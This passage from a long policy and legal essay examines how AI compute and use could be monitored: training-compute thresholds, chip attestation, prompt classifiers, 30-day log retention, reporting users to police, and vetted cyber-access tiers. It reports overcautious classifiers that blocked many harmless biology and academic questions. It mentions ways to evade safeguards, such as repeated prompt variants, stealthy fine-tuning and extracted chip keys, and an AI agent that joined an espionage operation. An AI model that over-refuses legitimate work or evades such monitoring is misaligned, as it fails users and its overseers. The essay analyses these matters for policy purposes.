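The table compares this with three thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The other two, mentioned above, come from California's law (10²⁶) and the revoked US order's provision on biological models (10²³). The last column assumes a rent of $2.50 per chip per hour and leaves out the cost of staff, data and failed attempts.

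| Operations | Time on 758 H100s | Time on one server with eight H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 4 days | 1 year | $175,000 |
| 10²⁵ | about 1 year | about 100 years | $17.5 million |
| 10²⁶ | over 10 years | about 1,000 years | $175 million |

Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times, because the chips can perform twice as many operations per second at the same TPP.

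So the rule covers companies far too small to train a leading model in any useful time. A threshold meant to identify frontier training could be much higher. According to National Law Review, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which this rule replaced, let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. But the 12 million TPP threshold is also far too high to detect a small group with a specialized biological model. One rented server could perform 10²³ operations in a year for $175,000, much less than the millions Aum Shinrikyo was willing to spend on its weapons.

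### Misuse or rivalry with China

Under the November rule, a terrorist cell with a company registered in France could rent 10,000 chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a Chinese firm that designs batteries would face the full procedure. The rule would not have covered Aum Shinrikyo, which had its headquarters in Japan. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of a long effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop advanced AI for military and civilian purposes.

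Other US policy has followed the same logic. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China itself. Sales of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own remote users. A limit tied to American purchases makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead, but it does nothing to stop a particular group from using the chips to develop a weapon.

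The two aims overlap beyond the case of state-sponsored hackers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a BIS policy of May 2025 that treats training a model for a company based in China or another embargoed country as a warning sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But the AI Diffusion Rule had addressed misuse more directly. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) summarizes the rule's stated goal as keeping advanced models away from malicious actors. The rule required licences to export the parameters of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, a control that the November rule formally abolished.

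### Attacks that need few chips

A compute threshold designed for misuse would face a deeper problem because using a model takes far less computing than training one. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, it produces. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to write a million tokens, as much text as several long books. The 758 chips in the example could do that in about a second. Monitoring usage totals could not pick out so small an amount, which might be all a plotter needed.

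Open-weight models widen the gap in monitoring, because a plotter can run them without renting chips. A 100-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up 50 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single H100. A sales register might record the chip's first buyer, but not who bought it second-hand.

Some dangerous models also take little computing power to train. Lu writes that malicious models of this kind already exist, but the work she cites is about speeding up AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Engineers cut its training time from 11 days to 67 hours. AlphaFold is not malicious, and the shorter time may mean only that more chips were working at once. The example does show that a scientifically important model can be far smaller than a leading chatbot. Lu also mentions attacks that involve too little extra training to be noticed, such as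 a small, precise change to a model that other people then download and trust.

Better methods reduce the computing needed for any given ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to predict text at a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If the same pace applied to a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, it would take 10²⁵ in just over two years and 10²³ in less than seven. A fixed threshold would miss more and more of the models with that ability. Lowering the threshold every year would extend monitoring to university laboratories and small companies, and eventually to people with a few chips in an office. Predicting text is a different skill from designing a pathogen, so the pace for a dangerous ability could be faster or slower.

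A register of large training runs would probably still pass the courts' lenient test of suitability, because it contributes something. But it does almost nothing to stop a plotter who uses an existing model, so supporters have to defend it on other grounds.

### The case for watching the largest training runs

The best argument for a register of large training runs depends on the same decline in cost. If a dangerous ability appears first in a model that costs $175 million to train, and seven years later in one that costs $175,000, a government that knows about the first model has seven years to prepare. It can have experts test the model, fund vaccines, warn the operators of power grids and tighten the sale of synthetic DNA. Egan and Heim cite early warning of sudden advances as one of the main reasons for checking cloud customers. On this view, the purpose of a register is to help officials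 learn what plotters will be able to do later, so it doesn't have to catch them.

The notice can be much shorter when a developer publishes a leading model's parameters, because everyone gets the model's abilities at once instead of waiting for training to become cheap. Thieves who copied the parameters would also avoid the wait. A register could still help in both cases if officials used it to find out, before publication, whether a model was dangerous and whether its developer had secured it. They would need the power to demand tests or delay a release, which is a separate measure with its own drawbacks.

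Officials may also learn nothing new from a reporting duty, because the few companies that train the largest models are well known and announce their products. The duty matters most for a company that would rather not disclose its work, such as a little-known firm working for a foreign state, and for unreleased models that a developer uses only internally.

A register would cost so little that even a small benefit might justify it. Suppose, using invented figures, that it cost $50 million a year and its warnings removed 1% of the risk of an attack that would do $20 trillion of damage. It would break even if the annual probability of such an attack were 0.025%, or one every 4,000 years. Someone who put the probability at 1 in 10,000 would still reject the register, but as a waste of money rather than an invasion of privacy, since it would contain only company names and amounts of computing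 power.

### Usage figures and encrypted content

Lu argues that the US Constitution limits this kind of monitoring. The government can probably require a cloud company to report objective usage figures, such as the number of chips a customer used to train a model in March, but probably cannot require it to break into the customer's encrypted data to find out why the model was trained.

Part of Lu's argument rests on the Fourth Amendment. Cloud companies need usage figures to run and bill their services, so the figures resemble the dialled phone numbers that the Supreme Court left unprotected in *Smith v. Maryland*. But Lu compares encrypted data to the contents of a locked briefcase, in which the owner keeps a reasonable expectation of privacy even when someone else holds it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which police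 may translate without a warrant. Lu sides with critics who reply that nobody can guess a good key the way anyone can learn a language. *Chatrie*, which the Supreme Court decided after she wrote, lends some support to her view that people can keep their rights in data a company holds for them.

The amendment restricts only the government, so it covers a cloud company's searches only if the company is acting as a government agent. Several US appeals courts have held that internet companies which choose to scan for images of child sexual abuse are not government agents, even though the law obliges them to report what they find. Lu thinks the January 2024 draft would have been safe for the same reason, because it required companies to report only training runs they already knew about. A law that ordered them to search customers' models would probably make them government agents. Two appeals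 courts have also held that police go beyond the company's own search when they open a file that software has flagged but no employee has opened, while two others have disagreed. Automatic classification of training runs would raise the same question.

Lu's other argument is based on the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. Courts usually allow compulsory business disclosures if they are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome, and the date and size of a training run should qualify. A court would look more strictly at a requirement to state that a customer's model could be used maliciously, because that is an opinion. Lu adds that an order to write decryption software would be compelled speech, because it would force a company that has promised privacy to write software that undermines it.

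This last step is the weakest. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a killer's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and no court settled the question. Some scholars regard encryption software as a tool, like a lock, that expresses nothing. Lu answers that the cloud companies' code reflects their public commitments to privacy. If that is enough, a company could gain constitutional protection for a product feature by advertising it, which judges may hesitate to allow.

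Her line also gives less protection to foreigners, the only people the 2024 draft covered. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A foreign company with data in an American data centre is in a different position, but it can't be sure of having the same rights as an American customer.

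Lu acknowledges that the line has a drawback as a policy, because the figures that are easiest to collect without intruding are not the ones most closely related to danger. A total of 10²⁴ operations could come from a weather model or an attempt to redesign a virus, and a monitor would have to look at the content to tell which.

### Hardware that proves a claim without revealing the data

Engineers have proposed ways to narrow this gap by letting a customer prove one fact about a training run while keeping the rest secret. In the simplest, the chip counts its own operations and signs the total with a built-in key, and the regulator checks the signature. Lu notes that firmware, the basic software inside a chip, could be limited to the information needed to verify compliance, such as how much computing took place and where. The regulator would no longer depend on the cloud company's word, and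 the company would not have to look at the customer's data.

A meter can't show whether the customer described the run honestly. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). While a model trains, the chips occasionally record a hash of its parameters, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the parameters but changes if any of them does. The developer keeps a full log of the training. Later, an inspector picks random stretches of the log, reruns that training on trusted computers, and checks that the results match the fingerprints. If 5% of the stretches are false, the chance that 60 random checks miss all of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The trusted computers can be in the developer's own building, so the data never leave it.

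A regulator could use confidential computing to answer narrower questions. The developer and the regulator would agree on a program that searches the training data for, say, the genomes of listed viruses and outputs only "yes" or "no". The program would run in the sealed part of the chip, which would sign a statement that this exact program had produced the answer. The regulator would learn only that answer, so a hospital's patient records in the data would stay private. However, a "no" would rule out only the genomes on the list, and the developer could run the program on a copy of the data with those genomes removed, unless the regulator could use the fingerprints to check that the copy matched the data used in the training run.

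All of these methods depend on hardware that its owner may want to defeat. An attacker who extracts a chip's secret key can sign false statements, and a state that has the chip and a good laboratory has plenty of time to try. Firmware that reports a total could also be updated to report more or to switch the chip off, so customers would have to trust whoever controls the updates. Even a perfect system would cover only chips built to support it. The H100s already in use would need replacing or at least new firmware, and someone planning an attack with a published model on an old chip would have no reason to install the update.

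## Monitoring what users ask AI systems

A register of computing power would not reveal someone who plans an attack by asking questions of an already trained model on a company's servers, because they don't need to train a model or rent chips. The company that runs the model can read their questions, along with everyone else's. How much this harms other users depends mostly on what the company does after its software first flags something.

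### From a classifier to the police

Suppose a graduate student asks a chatbot how bird flu adapts to mammals. A classifier, a smaller AI system trained to sort text into categories, checks the question and then the answer as the main model writes it. If the classifier finds nothing dangerous, the company doesn't need to keep the exchange. Otherwise, the company can block the answer or send the question to a weaker model. This inconveniences the student, but nobody at the company learns anything about her.

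The intrusion grows once the company stores the exchange. Software can then compare the student's question with her earlier ones, and with those from other accounts that share her payment card or internet address. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, a user asks about weaknesses in a company's software. In a later one, the user asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question is ordinary on its own, but together they suggest a break-in. To find such patterns, the AI company must keep a history of every user, including the student.

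Human review intrudes further, because the flagged conversations may also contain the student's health worries or her complaints about her supervisor. A reviewer who suspects her can close her account, and she may lose years of saved work. The company can still correct a mistake at that point, but it can't take back a report to the police, who may search her home and keep her name on file after clearing her. In 2022 The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

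### One attacker among twelve million users

Suppose that 1.2 billion people use AI services, that 100 of them are planning a mass attack, and that a classifier flags 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and about 1.2 million innocent people. The positive predictive value, meaning the share of flagged cases that are real, would be

99 / (99 + 1,200,000) ≈ 0.008%

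That is one attacker for every 12,000 or so innocent people. The classifier is very accurate, but the base rate of attackers is tiny.

The company could then apply a second check of the same quality to the people the first one flagged.

| Checks | Attackers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per attacker | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 1,200,000 | about 12,000 | 0.008% |
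| Two, fully independent | 98 | 1,200 | about 12 | 7.6% |
| Two, with some shared errors | 98 | 61,000 | about 620 | 0.16% |

Two checks are independent if an innocent person who trips the first is no more likely than anyone else to trip the second. This is rarely true, because both checks tend to wrongly flag the same people. For example, any software that looks for writing about dangerous viruses will repeatedly flag a vaccine researcher who writes about them every day. The last row assumes that a tenth of the people wrongly flagged by the first check are like her, and that the second check flags half of that tenth and 0.1% of the rest. The second check could still have an error rate of 0.1% across all users, so the problem would not show up in its overall accuracy.

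A second check is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as whether the account belongs to a known virology laboratory or its owner has tried to buy a dangerous strain. Human reviewers who read the same text with the software's warning attached are less useful.

Supporters of monitoring can fairly reply that 1.2 million flags are manageable. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 200,000 hours, a year's work for about 100 people, which a large company can afford. A company can also block an answer without knowing whether the user is guilty. If a wrongly blocked answer costs its user $5, the 1.2 million blocks cost $6 million, a small price for denying help to 99 attackers. If the company instead reported everyone flagged to the police, and each false report did $5,000 of harm, the cost would be $6 billion, and detectives would have to find the 99 attackers among 1.2 million names.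 The $5 and $5,000 figures are invented, but a false police report surely does its victim hundreds of times more harm than a lost answer.

Interpreting an error rate also requires knowing whether it applies to messages or people. If the 0.1% applies to messages, and each user sends 1,000 messages a year, the chance that an innocent user is flagged at least once in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This assumes that errors fall at random. In practice they cluster, so the classifier would flag fewer people but would flag nurses and microbiologists repeatedly.

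### The error rates of current classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, run alongside the company's live service. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic for refusal, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. The share of harmless exchanges wrongly flagged can't be much higher than 0.05%, because nearly all traffic is harmless, and it may be lower, because some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous. At that rate, a service with a billion exchanges a day could still wrongly refuse up to 500,000 of them.

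The system works in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more, which decides whether to refuse. In one version, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic, so a first-stage flag provides almost no information about a user, and a company that stored every such flag would soon have a file on most of its customers. The final version makes the checks partly independent by using one classifier to read the text and another to read the numerical signals inside the main model as it generates a response. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two together could outperform either alone, apparently because they detect partly different signs.

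Anthropic accepted far more errors when it released its Fable 5 model in June 2026. It blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, according to its paper *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months, and the company reasoned that misuse in biology could be catastrophic while a wrong block was merely frustrating. It also blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless.

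How often Claude Fable 5's safeguards affected users depended on what they asked. Anthropic estimated at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. In a small test, the independent tester seconds0 put 120 harmless academic questions to the model, and the classifier blocked 43 of them (36%). It blocked every high-school biology question but only 73% of those in virology, and none in mathematics or philosophy. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks in a test of long computer-based jobs. All three figures may be right, because academic tests contain much more science than everyday conversations do.

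In August Anthropic said it had cut these biology blocks by about 85%, although questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets users search for software vulnerabilities with the new model. So a false-positive rate can fall because a classifier has improved or because the company now allows requests it used to forbid. Outsiders can't tell from either percentage how many harmless requests the system still blocks.

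These figures all describe blocked answers. Before requiring companies to report users to the police, a legislature would need to know how many of the people reported by human reviewers turn out to be harmless, which classifier tests cannot measure.

### What searches for terrorists have yielded

Governments searched records about millions of people for a few attackers long before chatbots existed. In 2006 Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the libertarian Cato Institute argued that one popular method, predictive data mining, could not work. In this method, software learns the pattern of a crime from past cases and then searches for people who fit it. Banks can find credit-card fraud this way because they have a huge number of examples and can resolve a false alarm with a phone call. Terrorist attacks are too few and too varied to yield a reliable pattern. Jonas and Harper thought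 investigators should start from known suspects and follow their connections. In late August 2001, US agencies were already looking for two of the September 11 hijackers. Both were living in the country under their own names, and they shared addresses and phone numbers with others in the plot.

The US National Research Council concluded in 2008 that identifying terrorists automatically by data mining was neither feasible nor a desirable goal. It saw some use for software that helps analysts decide what to look at first, and wanted agencies to show that each programme worked.

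In the best-documented programme, the NSA collected the numbers, times and durations of a large share of American phone calls, and its analysts traced connections from suspects' numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to secret files, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Over seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Two of the board's five members opposed ending the programme. They thought the majority had defined success too narrowly, because records that show no link to anyone in the country can also help investigators decide where to look.

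Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, under which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to a suspect. The same board reported in 2020 that this version had cost about $100 million over four years and had led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI looked into one and took no further action, and opened an investigation based on the other. The NSA had shut the programme down in 2019, after finding that phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. The searches began with real suspects, so base rates do not explain this poor result. The records added little to what investigators could get by ordinary means, which is the comparison that the necessity step requires.

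Defenders of chat monitoring reply that the content of messages can be worth much more than a list of calls. In July 2014 the same board was much more favourable about a programme that collects the messages of chosen foreigners abroad, which it credited with the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 cases. Defenders also argue that a request for help in making a virus more contagious is closer to the crime than a phone number is. They add that the shortage of past cases matters less because developers can write as many examples of dangerous requests as they like, as Cunningham and colleagues did to train their classifiers.

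Developers can invent examples of forbidden requests to help them judge single questions, but they have hardly any examples of how a real plotter behaves over several months. The record of the earlier programmes is therefore a weaker argument against blocking single requests than against searching stored conversations for suspicious people.

### Thirty days of conversations

Anthropic nevertheless thinks it has to search stored conversations. On 9 June 2026 it began keeping all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, under the policy in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. This changed nothing for people with personal accounts, because the company already stored their conversations. The policy was aimed at businesses that had arranged zero data retention, under which Anthropic kept nothing.

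The company's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one gets through, or spread an espionage campaign over weeks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites a case from Anthropic's threat reports in which an AI agent took part in an operation against roughly 50 organizations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A classifier that retains nothing between exchanges would have difficulty detecting such activity.

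By default, Anthropic also prevents its staff from reading the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that the software flags, and the system records each access in a log that they can't alter. The company deletes the rest after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

Business customers still objected. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published by Anthropic, reports that many would have had to tell their own clients that a new company was holding their data, and rewrite contracts. Some work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own staff to do any review. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the 30 days coincided with a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, which brought "safety monitoring"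 uncomfortably close to "potential government visibility". This isn't evidence that officials read the logs, but it shows how quickly customers connect the two. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch* called the policy an unforced error because OpenAI and other rivals still offered zero retention. Anthropic had predicted that the policy would "be unpopular" and endanger the business if competitors did not follow, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

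In September Anthropic announced a different design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and opened a public beta on 23 November 2026. The customer still keeps 30 days of prompts and answers, but in its own cloud storage and under its own encryption keys. According to Metz, Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it alerts the customer. Help Net Security reports that these alerts contain no prompts or responses. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the conversations.

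Many users remain outside the new system, including customers on Microsoft's Foundry platform, who are still waiting for it. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that only eligible organizations can use the system, that personal accounts keep their existing terms, and that it does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the 30-day rule to the newer Fable 5.2 and lets eligible businesses go without retention for a limited time. According to an announcement by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that period ends on 31 December 2026 for Fable 5 and 5.1.

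The new design works well when a thief has stolen a bank's password, because the bank has a strong reason to investigate. But it also helps malicious customers. If a front company is planning an attack, the alert warns the plotters, and Anthropic has to decide, without reading what they wrote, whether to cut them off. Classifiers still screen each request in real time, and the eligibility rules should keep most front companies out, but the protection now depends partly on Anthropic knowing its customers. A pattern spread across several customers will also be harder to find when each one holds its own logs.

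The episode bears on the necessity step because Anthropic treated its own storage of the data as essential in June, yet by November it was offering an alternative that it considered good enough for the largest American banks. Under the alternative, the logs are still kept for 30 days, but Anthropic no longer holds them. The businesses that won this concession bring in most of the company's revenue. Individuals have no such leverage, although their conversations are more likely to be intimate. But a lone plotter is more likely to use a personal account than a business account covered by such an arrangement, so retention may do the most good on personal accounts. Even there, 30 days of logs would cover only a small part of a plot like Aum Shinrikyo's, which took years.

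### When to call the police

The most closely examined decision about reporting a user concerns a school shooting, far below the scale of catastrophic misuse. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner was describing scenarios of gun violence. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* summarizes how the company responded, according to the province's complaint. Reviewers judged that the user posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities. OpenAI's leaders decided that the case fell short of their "higher threshold" of a credible and imminent threat, and closed the account instead. The user continued with a second account. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people, six of them at the secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

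British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. The province's central claim, quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, is that one call to the national police "could have prevented the tragedy". OpenAI had cited the user's privacy, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting the police. The province replies that OpenAI already had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data to protect the public. No court has yet tested these allegations.

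It is hard to know whether a call to the police would have worked. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* reports that the police had dealt with the family before, over mental health and firearms. They may have known enough already and would have done nothing new, or a report about gun fantasies, added to what they knew about the guns, might have made them act.

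In hindsight, it is also easy to forget the other users whom OpenAI's reviewers worried about. Suppose the reviewers recommend reporting 1,000 people a year, one of whom will go on to kill eight. At the $7 million per life used earlier, those deaths are a loss of $56 million, so if a police visit has a 25% chance of preventing them, reporting the killer is worth $14 million. If a visit does $20,000 of harm to each innocent person, reporting everyone costs about $20 million, which isn't quite worth it. It would be worth it if a visit did half as much harm or were twice as likely to prevent the killings. Only OpenAI knows the real number of such cases, and without it nobody outside the company can say whether its threshold was reasonable.

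If an attack could kill a million people, the same calculation would justify reporting almost anyone with an odd interest in viruses. This repeats the reasoning of the one percent doctrine, and the remedy is similar to the German court's. A company should need specific facts, such as a chosen target or an attempt to obtain a pathogen, before it calls the police, but it should not wait until the threat is imminent. Someone with a gun can act the same afternoon, but a group growing bacteria may be a year from an attack, and the police would want to know well before then.

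Under current American law, an AI provider may disclose a user's messages to the police if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but it has no clear duty to do so (de Mello Barreto, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, 2025).

### When a company becomes an agent of the state

Lawmakers could create such a duty. In the United States, its wording would largely determine whether the monitoring counts as a government search. The rulings on child abuse images mentioned earlier depend on the difference between requiring companies to report and requiring them to search. De Mello Barreto quotes one of them, *United States v. Rosenow*: "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A similar AI law would require companies to report any weapons plot they came across, but would not require them to look for plots. California's Senate Bill 1047,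 which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

A company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to find less. Encryption already prevents Meta from reading WhatsApp messages. AI developers could similarly avoid seeing prompts by running models on users' own devices, and according to Metz, OpenAI is already testing a method that would hide prompts from its staff and systems even while the model is processing them. If developers took these steps, a reporting duty would produce very few reports.

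If the government ordered AI companies to scan every conversation, a court would probably treat the companies as government agents and the scan as a search of every user. Pressure short of an order might have the same result. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered rules that allowed, but did not require, private railways to test their workers for drugs. It treated the tests as government searches because the government had removed the legal obstacles, made clear that it wanted the tests and claimed a right to the results. Similar reasoning could apply to an AI company that scans voluntarily to avoid a threatened law.

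The court then upheld the railway tests, because impaired train crews are dangerous and the tests served a purpose beyond ordinary crime-fighting. A mandated scan could therefore be lawful, but the government would have to justify it under the same special-needs exception as the biology log. Scanning the private conversations of millions of people is much harder to defend than testing the crew after a train crash.

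Lawmakers might instead require companies to keep records and let the police obtain them with a court order. The Supreme Court upheld a similar requirement for banks in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), partly because the law covered specific kinds of transaction and did not give the government direct access. De Mello Barreto doubts that such limits would be enough for chatbots. Conversations with chatbots expose thoughts and relationships that bank records don't, and in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) an appeals court gave stored emails more protection than ordinary business records. The argument for protecting these conversations is weaker in one respect than the argument for protecting phone location data, because people choose to type their questions, while phones send their location automatically.

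De Mello Barreto proposes limits that would make a mandate easier to defend. Software would scan only for listed signs of catastrophic misuse, and companies could send the government only flagged conversations. Companies would delete what they held after a fixed period, and the police could not use the material for lesser crimes. An independent board would check for abuses, and users could sue if someone wrongly opened or shared their data. The right to sue matters more here than in ordinary criminal cases because American courts mainly deter unlawful searches by excluding the evidence from trial, which may not deter a government that cares more about stopping an epidemic than winning a prosecution.

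## Identity checks for users of AI models

An AI company often can't tell from a question about a weakness in a bank's network whether a security tester or a thief is asking. To find out, it can check who its users are. How intrusive this is depends mainly on whether the company checks everyone or only people who want capabilities it withholds from the public.

### What a check can establish

The ID check described in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* establishes a user's name. A fuller check also covers the user's employer, which the AI company can look up in a business register, and their purpose, such as testing a hospital's defences. The AI company mostly has to take the user's word about the purpose, although a contract with the hospital would support the claim.

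An identity check can't establish what a user intends. The Justice Department concluded that a scientist at an army research institute sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If that is right, the sender would have passed a check on his name, employer and stated purpose. A thief who takes over a verified account can do whatever its owner could, and people who run open-weight models face no check.

Even so, a check may deter attackers who hope to escape, because the police would know whom to look for. It also makes a ban harder to evade. According to British Columbia's complaint, the Tumbler Ridge killer kept using ChatGPT through a second account after OpenAI closed the first. A company that ties accounts to identity documents can recognize a returning user. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* notes that under OpenAI's 2025 check, each ID can verify only one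 organization within 90 days, so one person can't quickly collect many verified accounts.

These are arguments for checking everyone, but doing so would take a lot of users' time. Anthropic estimates that a check typically takes under five minutes. At five minutes each, checking 1.2 billion users would take them 100 million hours in total, while checking 200,000 security professionals would take about 17,000 hours.

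People who fail an identity check also lose more when the check is universal. If a company checks everyone, a person who fails loses help with homework, illness and work, while an attacker with a valid passport gets the full service. If it checks only people who want help with hacking, a person who fails loses only that help, and an attacker has to produce evidence of a professional need. The targeted check is therefore the less restrictive option at the necessity step of a proportionality test. Supporters of a universal check would have to show that bans that are harder to evade and better leads for the police justify the greater loss to people who fail.

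### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's publicly available models block most cybersecurity work beyond routine tasks such as code review, because the skills used to find and fix a weakness can also help an intruder exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) announced three tiers of looser restrictions for approved professionals. The programme absorbed Project Glasswing, which had given selected organizations access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The table summarizes the conditions in Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*.

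| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating intrusions, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack code | Authorized tests of power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Main evidence | ID or business registration, description of the work | Proof of testing experience, background checks on staff | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the Red Team tier blocks |
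| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Defense Access, the lowest tier, is the easiest to abuse because when a small company on a Team plan qualifies, every user in the company receives access, including people whose names Anthropic never checked. An organization with Red Team Access can add only members of the team named in its application.

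In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service until it fails. Help Net Security reports that software still blocks Red Team users in real time if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. The biology safeguards also stay in place. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists apply through a separate verification programme.

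Anthropic tested its access tiers by having its Opus 5.5 model attempt ten multistage cyber operations five times each. Without special access, software blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, it blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, it blocked none and the model completed 34 (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) points out that this is almost the same as the model's 67.6% success rate without safeguards. For tasks like these, protection in the Red Team tier therefore depends on vetting and later monitoring. The test measured neither, because it didn't include any applicants.

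Members must let Anthropic keep their conversations so that it can monitor them for misuse, unless their organization already has an exemption for the most capable models. Eligible organizations will be able to keep the data in their own cloud storage once Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November, is generally available. Until then, Anthropic holds both members' verified identities and their conversations about security weaknesses, which together reveal more than either does alone.

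Anthropic reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access with the US government. Officials may recognize a front company that Anthropic would miss, but their involvement gives one government influence over which foreign utilities can use the least restricted tools on their own systems. Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic could refuse an organization that might be compelled to share its access, and would be more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

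### OpenAI's two tiers

Leading AI models had refused legitimate requests from many cyber defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded in August 2026 by dividing its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, and adults and organizations can apply. Daybreak Red gives approved organizations access to models trained specifically for cybersecurity, including work on attack methods. Individuals can't currently apply for it.

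As in Anthropic's programme, the large jump in capability comes at the second tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several weaknesses together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The test measured how often a model answered the requests, so the 95% isn't a success rate for real attacks.

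OpenAI has since made the tiers stricter for its newer models. It keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Daybreak Blue users and loosens them only under Daybreak Red. An organization needs a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Members must also switch on the looser mode, which prevents ordinary requests from going through it by accident.

OpenAI vets individual applicants using a government ID check, customer checks and signals such as the condition of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Applicants also need a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account harder to steal. OpenAI monitors use and requires members to make legal declarations about their work. Its guide mentions no government review like the one for Anthropic's top tier. Neither guide states how many applicants the company has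 refused or how many approved users it later caught misusing a model. Those figures would be the best evidence on whether the vetting works.

### The Cato Institute's eight premises

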